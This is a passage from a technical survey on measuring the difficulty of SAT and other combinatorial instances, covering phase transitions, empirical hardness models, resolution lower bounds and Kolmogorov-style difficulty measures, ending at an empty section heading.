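Some of the hardest formulas have densities well below the threshold, so a low density doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy. Gent and Walsh (1994) found that formulas from the supposedly easy region were occasionally so hard that one took more work than a thousand formulas from the hard region. Gent and Walsh (1996) found the same pattern in several kinds of random SAT problem, including 3-SAT. At densities where most formulas are satisfiable, nearly all are easy, but a few are orders of magnitude harder than typical formulas at the threshold.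 Some of this may be bad luck in a single run, since effort varies most with the seed when formulas are satisfiable.

Adding redundant variables or clauses can bring a hard formula to any density without changing the problem, as Coarfa and colleagues point out. A standard encoding of Sudoku, for example, has 729 variables, one for each combination of cell and digit. It needs 81 clauses to require a digit in every cell and 8,748 to prevent a digit from repeating in a row, column or box, which gives a density of about 12 before adding the clues. Many encodings also include clauses that forbid two digits in one cell, though this already follows from the other clauses. They raise the density to 16, but the puzzle is the same. The figure of 4.27 holds for clauses drawn at random, so it doesn't help grade the difficulty of a Sudoku.

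### Solvers with a different curve

If the peak were a property of the formulas, it should appear with every solver. The 1992 report that documented the sharpening of the threshold also supported a conjecture by Mitchell and colleagues that hard random formulas are hard for any reasonable algorithm. Coarfa and colleagues tested this with three solvers that work very differently. They drew at least 100 formulas for each combination of size and density, with densities up to 15, and checked whether the median running time grew polynomially with the number of variables (for example, with its square) or exponentially.

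| Solver | How it works | Polynomial growth | Exponential growth | Peak near 4.26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRASP | Searches and learns clauses | Up to 3.5 | From about 3.8 | Yes |
| CPLEX | Turns clauses into inequalities and searches for a solution in zeros and ones | Up to 2.5 | From about 3 | Yes, but less pronounced |
| CUDD | Builds a compact diagram of all solutions | At 0.1 | From 0.5 or lower | No |

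CUDD's running time has no peak because CUDD adds the clauses to its diagram one at a time, and the diagram is largest after about 2n clauses. Later clauses add little to the running time, so a formula with a density of 4.26 takes about as long as one with a density of 10. The experiments at these densities were limited to formulas with up to 46 variables, but there is no obvious reason larger formulas would behave differently.

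The conjecture therefore holds only in part. Both solvers that search for a single solution peak near the threshold, and since CDCL solvers also search this way, a tester who uses one can expect a peak there too. But the point where exponential growth begins depends on the solver, and for all three it is well below the threshold.

Exponential growth may not be inevitable either. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Vyas and Williams, gives an algorithm that, when clauses are long, solves random formulas near the threshold faster than any known method solves the worst formulas. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The hypothesis says roughly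 that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some formulas. The reported disproof doesn't provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem or change the conflict counts of existing solvers, but it makes it harder to argue that those counts reflect a limit on all possible methods.

### Thresholds without hard instances

Some problems have a sharp threshold but hardly any hard instances. Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that problems with a fast general algorithm have no phase transition, or have one only at a small, fixed size. 2-SAT, in which every clause has two variables, is a counterexample because it has a proven threshold at a density of 1 and a fast algorithm that solves every formula. Parity problems, which are systems of true-or-false equations, are another.

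The Hamilton circuit problem is more surprising, because it is NP-complete and was the first example in the 1991 paper. That paper predicted that a better search method would leave the peak qualitatively the same. Vandegriend and Culberson (2011), in *The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*, wrote a backtracking program that deletes edges no circuit could use and restarts if the search takes too long. It solved all 1.19 million random graphs they tried, which had 100 to 1,500 vertices and lay on both sides of the threshold and close to it. A check before the search ruled out all 549,873 graphs without a circuit. Of the graphs with a circuit, 98.3% took no backtracking, and the worst case took 7.5 search nodes per vertex.

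A Hamiltonian circuit has to enter and leave every vertex, so a vertex with fewer than two edges rules it out. In a large random graph, that is almost always the only obstacle. As one adds edges at random, a circuit appears at about the moment when the last vertex gets its second edge. A program that counts each vertex's edges can therefore recognise nearly all the graphs that have no circuit. Vandegriend and Culberson think earlier researchers saw a peak because their programs lacked such checks and their graphs were small. Their own program also needed long searches for a few small graphs, including one with 48 vertices that took 1.28 million search nodes.

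A single long run can be weak evidence that an instance is hard. Vandegriend and Culberson ran a program on a 100-vertex graph that was still unsolved after more than 26 million search nodes. When they ran it again with restarts turned off, it proved in three nodes that the graph has no Hamiltonian circuit. The graph has a small flaw that is easy to detect from a few starting points and very hard to detect from the others. They conclude that hardness is always relative to an algorithm. For any single graph, even a trivial program can give the right answer if that answer is built in.

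### Choosing instances by density

For a benchmark of random 3-SAT formulas, the threshold is still a useful guide to difficulty. A tester who wants 50-variable formulas that are hard for a CDCL solver can use about 213 clauses, or 100 for easy ones. Adding variables while keeping the same ratio of clauses to variables makes the formulas harder. This method doesn't require running a solver, so it also works for formulas too large for any solver to finish.

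For other kinds of puzzle, the tester first has to do a set of trial runs to find out whether there is a peak and where it is. Even then, the density describes the whole batch and doesn't determine how hard each formula is. Two formulas with 50 variables and 213 clauses have the same density, but one may take the solver many times as many conflicts as the other, and one may be satisfiable while the other is not.

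The tester also needs the correct answers, and near the threshold the density doesn't predict them because about half of the formulas are satisfiable. For a benchmark that needs only satisfiable formulas, the standard approach is to draw formulas at random and discard the ones that a solver proves UNSAT, according to *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* by Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues. Since the tester usually runs a solver on every formula anyway, they can also record the conflicts.

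## Empirical hardness models and predicting effort from features

The talk *Empirical Hardness Models* (Leyton-Brown, 2011) shows that the running time of the solver Kcnfs varies a lot even among random formulas with the same clause density. An empirical hardness model is a statistical model that tries to account for this variation by using many features of an instance to predict how much work one particular solver will do. If the predictions are good, effort follows from properties that a tester can measure without solving the instance, and isn't just an accident of the run.

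### Building a hardness model

Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham (2002), in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, introduced the method and tried it on nine kinds of auction problem. A longer article by the same three researchers, *Empirical Hardness Models* (2009), divides it into five steps:

1. Choose a solver. Its inner workings don't matter, so a commercial program with secret code will do.
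2. Choose a distribution of instances, for example random 3-SAT formulas with 100 to 300 variables.
3. List features that are quick to compute and that any instance has, however someone generated it.
4. Draw thousands of instances, compute their features and record the solver's effort on each.
5. Fit a formula that predicts effort from the features on part of the data, and test it on the rest.

The third step, choosing the features, takes the most skill. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu et al., 2012) lists 138 features for SAT. The simplest are the numbers of variables and clauses. Others describe a graph in which two variables are linked if they share a clause, such as how many neighbours a typical variable has. Balance features measure how often variables occur with and without a negation. Probing features come from very short solver runs, such as the number and length of the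 clauses a CDCL solver learns in two seconds.

Probing measures the start of a search, so its results are visible properties only in a loose sense. But the solver used for probing can differ from the one whose effort is being predicted. In earlier work, Hutter and colleagues found that probing with one type of solver often helps predict the effort of another type.

### The regression formula and a worked prediction

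The simplest common way to fit the formula is ridge regression. Let each row of a matrix X hold one instance's features, plus a constant 1, and let y hold the base-10 logarithms of the solver's effort. The weights are

w = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number that keeps the weights from becoming huge when two features are nearly redundant. With ε = 0, this is ordinary linear regression. To predict the log effort on a new instance, one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

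This invented example uses four formulas and one feature, the depth that short trial searches reach before hitting a contradiction. The depth is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Formula | Depth | Conflicts | Log of conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| B | −1 | 250 | 2.4 |
| C | 1 | 2,500 | 3.4 |
| D | 1 | 6,300 | 3.8 |

XᵀX has a 4 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, and Xᵀy is (11.6, 2.8). With ε = 0.001, the weights are 11.6/4.001 ≈ 2.90 and 2.8/4.001 ≈ 0.70, so

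log effort ≈ 2.90 + 0.70 · depth

For a new formula with a depth of 0.5, the prediction is 3.25, or about 1,780 conflicts. If the solver actually needs 3,550 conflicts, the true logarithm is 3.55 and the error is 0.30. Because the error is in base-10 logarithms, the predicted number of conflicts is too low by a factor of 10^0.30, or about two. Researchers usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 0.5 corresponds to a typical factor of about 3, and an RMSE of 1 to a factor of 10.

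A weighted sum misses features that matter only in combination, so many models also include the squares of features and the products of all pairs. With 30 features, this gives 495 inputs. The other main method, the random forest, averages the predictions of many regression trees, each grown with some random choices. A regression tree sorts the training instances into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether an instance has more than 5,000 clauses. It then predicts the effort for a new instance from the average log effort of the group that instance falls into.

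### Predicting the difficulty of auctions

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods, and the seller wants the set of compatible bids that brings in the most money. If one bidder offers 5 for a table and chair together, another offers 3 for the table and a third offers 4 for the chair, the seller should accept the last two bids. With hundreds of goods, finding the best set of bids is NP-complete.

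Leyton-Brown and colleagues used ten different generators to create 4,987 auctions with about 1,000 bids on 256 goods, and solved them with CPLEX. Although the auctions were nearly the same size, solve times ranged from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours. On held-out auctions, the model that included products of features had an RMSE of 0.31, or a factor of two, and 98% of its predictions were within a factor of ten. On a second set, in which the size also varied, the RMSE was 0.54 and 93% of predictions were within a factor of ten, compared with only 64% without the products.

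Auction size mattered less than the researchers had expected. At every size they could handle, some auctions took less than a second to solve and others took days. The more useful features included how many other bids a bid rules out, and a measure from the solution to an easier version of the problem, in which the seller may accept fractions of bids. Six well-chosen inputs, most of them products of features, predicted the running time better than a weighted sum of all 30 features.

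Surprisingly, auctions with more conflicts between bids took CPLEX longer, even though more conflicts leave fewer combinations to search. Leyton-Brown and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints either slow down CPLEX's calculation at each search node or make its estimates less accurate. If they are right, the pattern depends partly on how CPLEX works, and a different kind of solver might solve the same auctions quickly.

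The accuracy may also overstate how well the method works. Some of the ten generators produced only easy auctions, so a model could do fairly well just by identifying which generator an auction came from. Random 3-SAT at a fixed density is a stricter test because all the formulas come from the same generator.

### Random formulas at a fixed density

*Understanding Random SAT* (2004) ran this test with the solvers Kcnfs, OKsolver and Satz. It fitted models to random 3-SAT formulas, both with varying densities and with a fixed density, and reported "surprisingly accurate models" in every case.

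When the density varied, the most important feature for Kcnfs was the density's distance from 4.26, according to Leyton-Brown. When the density was fixed, the best features came from probing. One measured how close a local search, which starts with a complete assignment and keeps flipping variables to satisfy more clauses, came to a solution. Another was the depth of trial searches. Since each guess can double the number of branches, a typical depth of 10 guesses suggests about a thousand branches, and 20 suggests about a million.

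Prediction is much simpler if one separates satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas. One feature is then enough for each kind (the local search result for satisfiable formulas, the estimated search size for unsatisfiable ones), and clause density is no longer important. But a tester doesn't know which kind a formula is before solving it. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2007), in *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, therefore fit a separate model for each kind, estimate the probability that a new formula is satisfiable, and use that probability to combine the two predictions.

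Solver effort on random formulas is quite regular, but a tester has to run a short search to detect much of the regularity, because they can't see it from the list of clauses alone.

### Accuracy across solvers and problems

Hutter and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 11 solvers and 35 sets of instances. Besides SAT, they covered the travelling salesman problem and mixed integer programming, which means optimising a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. They stopped every run after an hour. The table gives some of their results for instances they had not used to fit the models.

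| Solver | Instances | RMSE, ridge regression | RMSE, random forest | Forest error as a factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniSat | Mixed SAT Competition formulas | 1.01 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| MiniSat | Hardware verification (IBM) | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| CryptoMiniSat | Hardware verification (IBM) | 0.65 | 0.41 | 2.6 |
| CPLEX | Planning woodpecker habitats | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| CPLEX | Mixed public integer programs | 270,000,000 | 0.64 | 4.4 |
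| Gurobi | Mixed public integer programs | 1.51 | 1.17 | 15 |
| Concorde | Random travelling salesman problems | 0.41 | 0.45 | 2.8 |

MiniSat's running times on the competition formulas varied by almost six orders of magnitude, so a typical error of a factor of three is small. Much of this accuracy comes from features that describe a formula's structure rather than its size. On the IBM formulas, a random forest given only the numbers of variables and clauses was typically off by a factor of 13, compared with 1.5 for one given all the features.

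The time limit probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. Hutter and colleagues counted every run that reached the limit as exactly one hour, so a prediction of one hour would count as correct even if the formula needed a week. The average time on the competition formulas was 2,009 seconds, which suggests many runs reached the limit.

Effort also depends on the random seed, so some of the remaining error would persist even with better features. The forests' largest error on SAT, typically a factor of 7.6, was for a local search solver, which makes many random choices, on satisfiable random formulas. The typical error was a factor of 4.6 for a second local search solver on the same formulas, and 2.3 for MiniSat on a mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable random formulas. This fits the earlier finding that effort is least repeatable on satisfiable formulas, though MiniSat was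 tested on a different set of formulas.

### SATzilla and choosing a solver

The best-known application of hardness models is SATzilla, a program that chooses which of its several SAT solvers to run. It computes a formula's features, predicts how each solver will do and picks the one with the best prediction (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011, *SATzilla*). SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, and five more medals in 2009. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, proposes a simpler alternative that looks up the most similar formulas in a training set, but calls SATzilla the most successful program of its kind.

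SATzilla won these medals with ridge regression models whose predictions were often off by nearly a factor of ten. Such rough predictions are good enough because a large error still leaves two solvers in the right order if one needs a second and the other an hour. If they need 50 and 60 seconds, choosing the wrong one wastes only ten seconds. The same approach worked for auctions. Compared with always running the fastest of three programs, running the one predicted to be fastest took only about 9% longer on average, while always running CPLEX took about three times as long.

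The RMSE figures are more relevant evidence for a difficulty scale than a competition win, because SATzilla has to rank solvers on one formula, while a benchmark designer has to rank formulas for one solver. If all of SATzilla's predictions for a formula were a hundred times too high, it would still choose the right solver, but the formula would end up in the wrong place on the scale. The RMSE figures imply that a hardness model can usually distinguish an instance that takes 100 conflicts from one that takes 10,000, but often can't distinguish it from one that takes 200.

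### Instance space analysis

Smith-Miles and colleagues developed instance space analysis to show why an instance is hard and what kinds of instance a benchmark lacks, which a single predicted number can't show. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) explains that the method plots each instance as a point on a map, using features that correlate with difficulty for particular solvers. The region where a solver does well is called its footprint.

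*Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions* (2022) applies the method to the problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. It describes each instance by nine features and combines them into two coordinates, which place the instance on a map. The coordinates are chosen so that the features and the running time of a solver called Combo change as steadily as possible across the map. In one of the paper's two data sets, the hardest instances are in several regions of the map. Two instances can therefore take Combo equally long for different structural reasons, and a single effort score would not show the difference.

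For a benchmark designer, the map is mainly useful for finding gaps. Researchers have filled such gaps by evolving new instances, which means repeatedly altering existing ones and keeping those that move toward a gap. Filling gaps complements an even spread of effort, since a set of puzzles could cover every level of effort and still contain only one structural type.

The map depends on which solvers the researchers include because, according to *Algorithm Instance Footprint* (2023), the method selects the features that best predict performance on average across all of them. The same paper points out that people still interpret the maps largely by eye. *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) is the first to apply the method to finding the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another.

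### Predictions outside the training distribution

All the accuracy figures above come from test instances of the same kind as the training instances. Leyton-Brown and colleagues warn that a model may happen to work on another distribution, but "there is no guarantee that it will do so". For example, a model fitted to satisfiable formulas can make large errors on unsatisfiable ones, and vice versa, even when both come from the same random generator.

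Ridge regression and random forests tend to fail in different ways. Ridge regression extrapolates beyond the training data, where products of features can become enormous. The RMSE of 270,000,000 in the table comes from absurdly large or small predictions for a few integer programs. These programs came from the same collection as the training data, but the collection was so varied that a few were unlike the rest. A random forest can't produce such extreme predictions because it only averages efforts from the training data. For the same reason, it can't predict more effort than the hardest training instance took. If that was 10,000 conflicts, the prediction for an instance that needs a million will be at most 10,000.

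This limits how useful hardness models are for grading a benchmark. Testers most want predictions for instances that are too hard to solve, but there is no training data for those. For easy instances, running the solver is often quicker than computing the features. MiniSat took 0.89 seconds on average to solve a set of software verification formulas, while computing all the features took 59 seconds and computing just the quickest ones took 4.9. The models are therefore mainly useful for instances in between, where the solver takes minutes or hours and the tester has time to run it on a sample but not on everything. Hardness models can also help to generate instances, since a tester can discard those with the wrong predicted effort before running the solver.

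A model's predictions also apply only to the solver it was fitted to. Leyton-Brown and colleagues don't consider this a drawback, and doubt that hardness independent of any algorithm is well defined.

Extending these results from solvers to people or AI models is an even larger step, because none of these experiments recorded how people or AI models performed. Verma's two families of UNSAT formulas show how this can fail. A hardness model for Glucose could probably distinguish the families, since Glucose ran into many more conflicts on one of them. The model would then predict Glucose's effort well but not help predict which family the AI models get wrong.

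Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of hand-made features. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) studies the use of language models to extract features and choose algorithms. Such features could save a lot of work on problems for which nobody has written a feature list. But in AI evaluation, if the language model that supplies the features is also being tested, the difficulty values are no longer independent of the models under test.

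## Whether effort belongs to the task or to the solver

Leyton-Brown and colleagues' doubt directly concerns the second premise, that solver effort reflects the task and not just the solver. Some formulas take every ordinary CDCL solver exponential time, although a person or a different kind of program can settle them almost at once.

### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The best-known example is a formula that can be satisfied only if 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes without sharing. It has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7". Of its 561 clauses, 11 require each pigeon to be in at least one hole, and 550 forbid sharing, one for each of the 55 pairs of pigeons and each of the 10 holes. A person counts the pigeons and the holes and answers UNSAT, and would do the same for 1,001 pigeons and 1,000 holes.

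Resolution, the rule CDCL solvers use to derive learned clauses, has no such shortcut. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, give the stronger result that every resolution proof for n holes and n + 1 pigeons has at least 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ > 0 and all large enough n.

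They prove it with Pavel Pudlák's courtroom game. A defendant maintains that the pigeons fit, and a prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 7?" until the answers openly contradict each other. The prosecutor takes notes, may erase some of them, and follows a book with one page for every set of notes that can come up. Each clause of a resolution proof corresponds to at most two pages, so a short proof would give a thin book. The defendant places n/4 pigeons at random before the trial. For any other pigeon, the defendant answers "no" until the notes rule out half of the holes, and then picks one of the remaining holes. To win, the prosecutor needs detailed notes on n/4 pigeons at once. Each page of such notes is consistent with only an exponentially small share of the random placements, so the book needs exponentially many pages.

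The theorem doesn't give a number for ten holes because δ may be small. *Exponential lower bounds for Resolution* (Hirsch, 2026) gives one for solvers that guess and backtrack without learning clauses. Their search tree needs at least 2^n leaves for n holes, which is 1,024 for 10 holes and over a million for 20.

The obstacle is specific to resolution. Haken notes that extended resolution, which can also introduce new variables as abbreviations, has proofs of polynomial length. Each step of the proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. Starting with 11 pigeons and 10 holes, if pigeon 11 is in hole 3 and another pigeon is in hole 10, that other pigeon can move to hole 3. New variables describe the resulting placement of 10 pigeons in 9 holes, and the proof repeats the step until two pigeons have to share one hole.

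The comparison with a person is a little unfair, because the person has been told that the problem is about pigeons. Someone who saw only 561 clauses over variables numbered 1 to 110 would first have to work out what they describe. Counting therefore makes the task easy as people usually state it, but a solver never receives it in that form.

### Parity problems

Parity problems are another case where the right method removes the difficulty. Take a triangle with a true-or-false variable on each edge, x, y and z, and require exactly one true edge at every corner. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, and counting only whether sums are odd or even, this gives three equations:

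x + y = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

Adding the equations gives an even number on the left, because every edge occurs twice, and 3 on the right, so they contradict each other. The same construction works on any connected graph. Each edge gets a variable, and each vertex gets an equation that fixes whether the number of true edges meeting there is odd or even. The equations have no solution if an odd number of vertices require an odd number of true edges. Translating the equations into clauses gives a Tseitin formula, named after Grigori Tseitin, who studied such formulas in the 1960s.

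A program that adds equations can solve any such system by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. It uses one equation to remove a variable from all the others, then moves on to the next variable. With n variables and about as many equations, this takes about n³ very simple steps, or a billion for 1,000 variables. The method works equally well for random XORSAT, in which each equation links a few variables picked at random.

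Both kinds of problem can be exponentially hard for resolution. An equation with three variables becomes four clauses, each forbidding one combination of values, and resolution has no rule for adding two equations. It has to simulate the addition with clauses, and it needs more clauses when the sum contains more variables.

### Why expansion forces long proofs

Whether a Tseitin formula is hard for resolution depends on its graph. It is hard if the graph is an expander, meaning that every set of vertices, up to some large share of the graph, has many edges leading out of it. Alasdair Urquhart proved this in the 1980s. Hirsch gives a shorter proof using clause width, which is the number of variables or negated variables in a clause.

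Suppose the graph has 300 vertices. For each clause in the proof, count the smallest number of vertex equations that together imply it. The count is 1 for an original clause. For the final contradiction it is 300, because in a well-connected graph any smaller set of equations has a solution. A resolution step combines two clauses, and the new clause's count can't be larger than the sum of theirs. Two clauses with counts below 100 therefore can't produce one with a count above 200, so the proof must contain a clause with a count between 100 and 200.

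That clause has to be wide. Let U be the smallest set of vertices whose equations imply it, and take an edge that leads out of U. This edge occurs in only one of U's equations, so flipping its value changes only that equation. If the clause didn't mention the edge, the equation could always be satisfied by flipping it, which would make the equation superfluous. Since U has no superfluous equations, the clause mentions every edge that leads out of U. If at least one edge leaves U for every ten vertices in it, the clause has a width of at least 10. In a graph with 3,000 vertices, the width is at least 100.

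The last step is a theorem by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson from 2001, which shows that short proofs can be made narrow. A short proof has few wide clauses, and some variable (or its negation) must occur in a good share of them. Making it true satisfies all of those clauses at once, so they drop out. A few repetitions remove all the wide clauses, and the remaining narrow pieces fit together into a proof that is only slightly wider. Read in the other direction, the theorem says that formulas without narrow proofs have no short ones. For clauses with three parts, *Narrow Proofs May Be Maximally Long* (2014) gives the bound as

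size ≥ 2^(c · w²/n)

where w is the necessary width, n the number of variables and c a constant. On an expander, w grows in proportion to n, so w²/n does too, and the proof length is exponential in n.

The bound gives little information about small formulas. If each vertex has three edges, the 300-vertex graph has 450 variables, and w²/n is 100/450, or about 0.2. The theorem explains why effort grows so fast with size, but a tester still has to run the solver to find out how hard a particular 450-variable formula is. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) uses the same method to show that this rule, which children learn in primary school, is also hard for resolution.

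The same argument gives no useful result on a ladder-shaped graph. Cutting only the two rails splits a ladder of any length in two, so a proof can proceed from one end to the other using narrow clauses. Verma compared two closely matched families, Tseitin formulas on ladders, which are easy for solvers, and Tseitin formulas on expanders, which are hard.

### Effort and the shortest proof

These theorems suggest a weaker version of the second premise. Perhaps solver effort measures how hard the task is for resolution, which would at least be the same for all CDCL solvers, even if it may not measure the task itself. Mikša and Nordström's tests on a family of formulas, in *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas*, support half of this.

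The formulas come from a square table with four variables in each row and column, plus one extra variable added somewhere. At least half of the variables in every row must be true, and at least half in every column must be false. A table with 26 rows has 105 variables, of which at least 53 must be true and at least 53 false. That would take 106 variables, so the formula cannot be satisfied. Earlier researchers had published one formula of this size as a challenge to solve in under 24 hours.

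Mikša and Nordström proved that random formulas of this kind need exponentially long resolution proofs, and in their experiments CDCL solvers couldn't solve formulas with slightly more than 100 variables. But Sat4j, a solver that can detect and use counting constraints, solved the challenge formula in less than a second. The lower bounds apply to a CDCL solver only if it doesn't count, solve linear equations or introduce new variables. Adding any one of these abilities can turn some of the hardest formulas in a benchmark into some of the easiest.

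The other half of the weaker premise fails in the same experiments. The hardest formulas had their variables in a regular pattern close to the table's diagonal. These formulas provably have short resolution proofs, but the solvers didn't find them. When Mikša and Nordström told a solver in which order to guess the variables, it finished much faster. The length of the shortest proof is therefore only a lower limit on effort. A high conflict count can mean that no short proof exists or that the solver's rules of thumb are bad for this formula, and the count alone doesn't show which.

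### The stored-answer objection

Taking the least time any possible program needs would remove the solver from the definition, but for a single instance this time is always close to zero. A program that ignores its input and prints "UNSAT" solves the pigeonhole formula instantly, and another program prints the solution of one particular Sudoku.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) uses division as an example. Working out 1252/626 seems harder than working out 6/3, but if either is the only problem in the test, the best program just prints 2.

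Complexity theory usually avoids this problem by asking how running time grows over an infinite family of instances. Haken's theorem is meaningful because no stored table can hold every pigeonhole formula. A refinement is the complexity core, an infinite set of instances on which every correct algorithm is slow, with at most finitely many exceptions. *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) explains why cores don't help with single instances. The definition has to allow exceptions because any algorithm can be patched with a table of answers, and a core remains a core after any finite change. A benchmark is a finite set, so adding all of it to a core or removing all of it would still leave a core.

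The known fixes all count the length of the program as well as its running time, so storing an answer adds to the measured effort.

### Levin's measure

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of its running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it for a string of bits and mentions a version for producing a string y from a given string x:

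Kt(y | x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program p turns x into y within t steps }

Here x could be a formula and y its solution. Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the time, so it produces y after about 2^Kt steps. Kt is thus the logarithm of the time a search with no prior knowledge would take. If solutions are quick to check, as with SAT, this search is as fast as the best possible algorithm up to a constant factor. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, calls such constants "horrendously large". If the best program has 1,000 bits, the factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301.

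Constants of this kind make Kt almost useless for small puzzles. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and one solution. A program that stores the solution needs about 100 bits and 100 steps, so it scores about 100 + 7. A solver with 10,000 bits of code that finds the solution in a million steps scores 10,000 + 20. Storing the solution gives a far lower score, and still would if the solver needed only a thousand steps. Nearly every 100-variable formula with one patternless solution therefore has a Kt of about 107, however much searching it takes to solve.

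One can fix this by changing the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. If it has a ten-bit built-in instruction that means "run Glucose", a formula that takes Glucose a million steps scores about 30, and one that takes it a thousand steps scores about 20. Changing the machine matters here because it can shift scores by thousands of bits, while the differences between puzzles are about ten. In theory the change matters little, since it shifts scores by at most a constant and slows programs down only slightly. A tester who builds Glucose into the reference machine is also still choosing a solver.

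UNSAT formulas need a further change, because the answer is a single bit that any short program can print. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) measures a proof of the answer instead:

i_P(F) = min { Kt(w | F) : w is a proof of F in the system P }

If P is resolution, the score is at least the logarithm of the shortest proof's length, since writing a proof takes at least one step per symbol. For the pigeonhole formulas, the score then grows in proportion to the number of holes. If P is extended resolution, a short program can write out their short proofs, so the score grows only with the logarithm of the number of holes. The measure therefore requires choosing a proof system instead of a solver.

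Kt also takes a lot of work to compute. The time term makes it computable in exponential time, whereas no program can compute ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, which lacks that term. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), no polynomial-time method for Kt is known, but nobody has proved that one is impossible.

### Instance complexity

Ko and colleagues take a different approach. They fix a time limit and ask how long a program has to be. Their programs may answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". For an instance x of a yes-or-no problem A and a time limit t, which depends on the length of the input, the instance complexity is

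ic^t(x : A) = min { |p| : p always stops within t, never gives a wrong answer about A, and decides x }

(Franco and colleagues, in research on human problem solving, use "instance complexity" for a different quantity.) A program may specialise in x and output "don't know" for every other input, but it has to recognise x to do so. Storing a description of x with the answer always works, so the instance complexity is at most about K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within the time limit. An instance is intrinsically hard if its instance complexity is close to this limit, which means that no fast method does much better on x than treating it as a special case and looking up the answer.

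This definition handles the earlier examples well. One short program can recognise pigeonhole formulas of any size, return UNSAT for them and return "don't know" for all other formulas. The instance complexity of pigeonhole formulas therefore stays below a fixed constant, even though a CDCL solver's effort grows very quickly with formula size. The same is true of Tseitin formulas, because a program can recover the equations from the clauses and apply Gaussian elimination.

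The theory also best supports the second premise, because it implies that some instances are hard for every method. Ko and colleagues proved, under a widely believed assumption about exponential time, that SAT has infinitely many intrinsically hard formulas. Fortnow lists a later result that assumes only that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Random Strings Make Hard Instances* (Buhrman and Orponen, 1996) shows without any such assumption that, for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, the number of hard instances grows exponentially with their length.

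A tester can't use these theorems to pick out a single hard formula for a benchmark, because they hold only up to an unspecified constant, which may be larger than the whole description of a small puzzle. Ko and colleagues suspected that instance complexity is uncomputable but left the question open. The measure also doesn't capture differences between instances of an easy problem. A problem has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when some polynomial time limit keeps the complexity of all its instances below one constant. By this measure, adding 2 and 3 is about as complex as adding two hundred-digit numbers.

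### Difficulty relative to a task

Hernández-Orallo starts from tasks, such as Sudoku or division, and defines the difficulty of an instance relative to its task. A program π is acceptable for a task μ if its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. The effort behind a program is

LS(π, μ) = L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)

where L is its length in bits and S the average number of steps it takes. The difficulty of the task is the smallest LS of any acceptable program. For an infinite task, storing the answers one by one no longer works.

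To get the difficulty of one instance x, Hernández-Orallo considers only programs that are the best for the whole task at some tolerance. One version of the definition is

difficulty(x | μ) = min { L(π) + log₂ S(π, x) : π is best for μ at some tolerance and solves x }

A program that prints the answer to one Sudoku is not the best Sudoku program at any tolerance, so it doesn't count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best program at a tolerance of 30% is 2,000 bits long and does no guessing, and that the best program at zero tolerance is 3,000 bits long and does a full search. A puzzle that the first program solves in 2^10 steps has a difficulty of 2,000 + 10 = 2,010. Two puzzles that need the second program, and take it 2^12 and 2^25 steps, have difficulties of 3,012 and 3,025. Among the puzzles that need search, difficulty and solver effort give the same order. So on this definition,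 a fixed solver's effort does measure difficulty, provided the solver is the best program for the task.

Tasks with an element of chance need one more term, the logarithm of the number of trials it takes to confirm that a program is good enough. If the task requires a success rate of 80% and the program achieves 90%, about 35 trials are enough at 95% confidence, which adds about 5 to the difficulty. The term is zero for a puzzle whose solution can be checked directly.

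Hernández-Orallo acknowledges problems with the definition. Finding the best program is the hardest part of applying it, and it gives no difficulty value to an instance that none of the best programs solve. Two division programs may also be equally short and equally fast on average, while one is much faster on 7674/2558. The reference machine then determines which program counts as the best, and therefore how difficult that division is.

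### When a fixed solver is a fair standard

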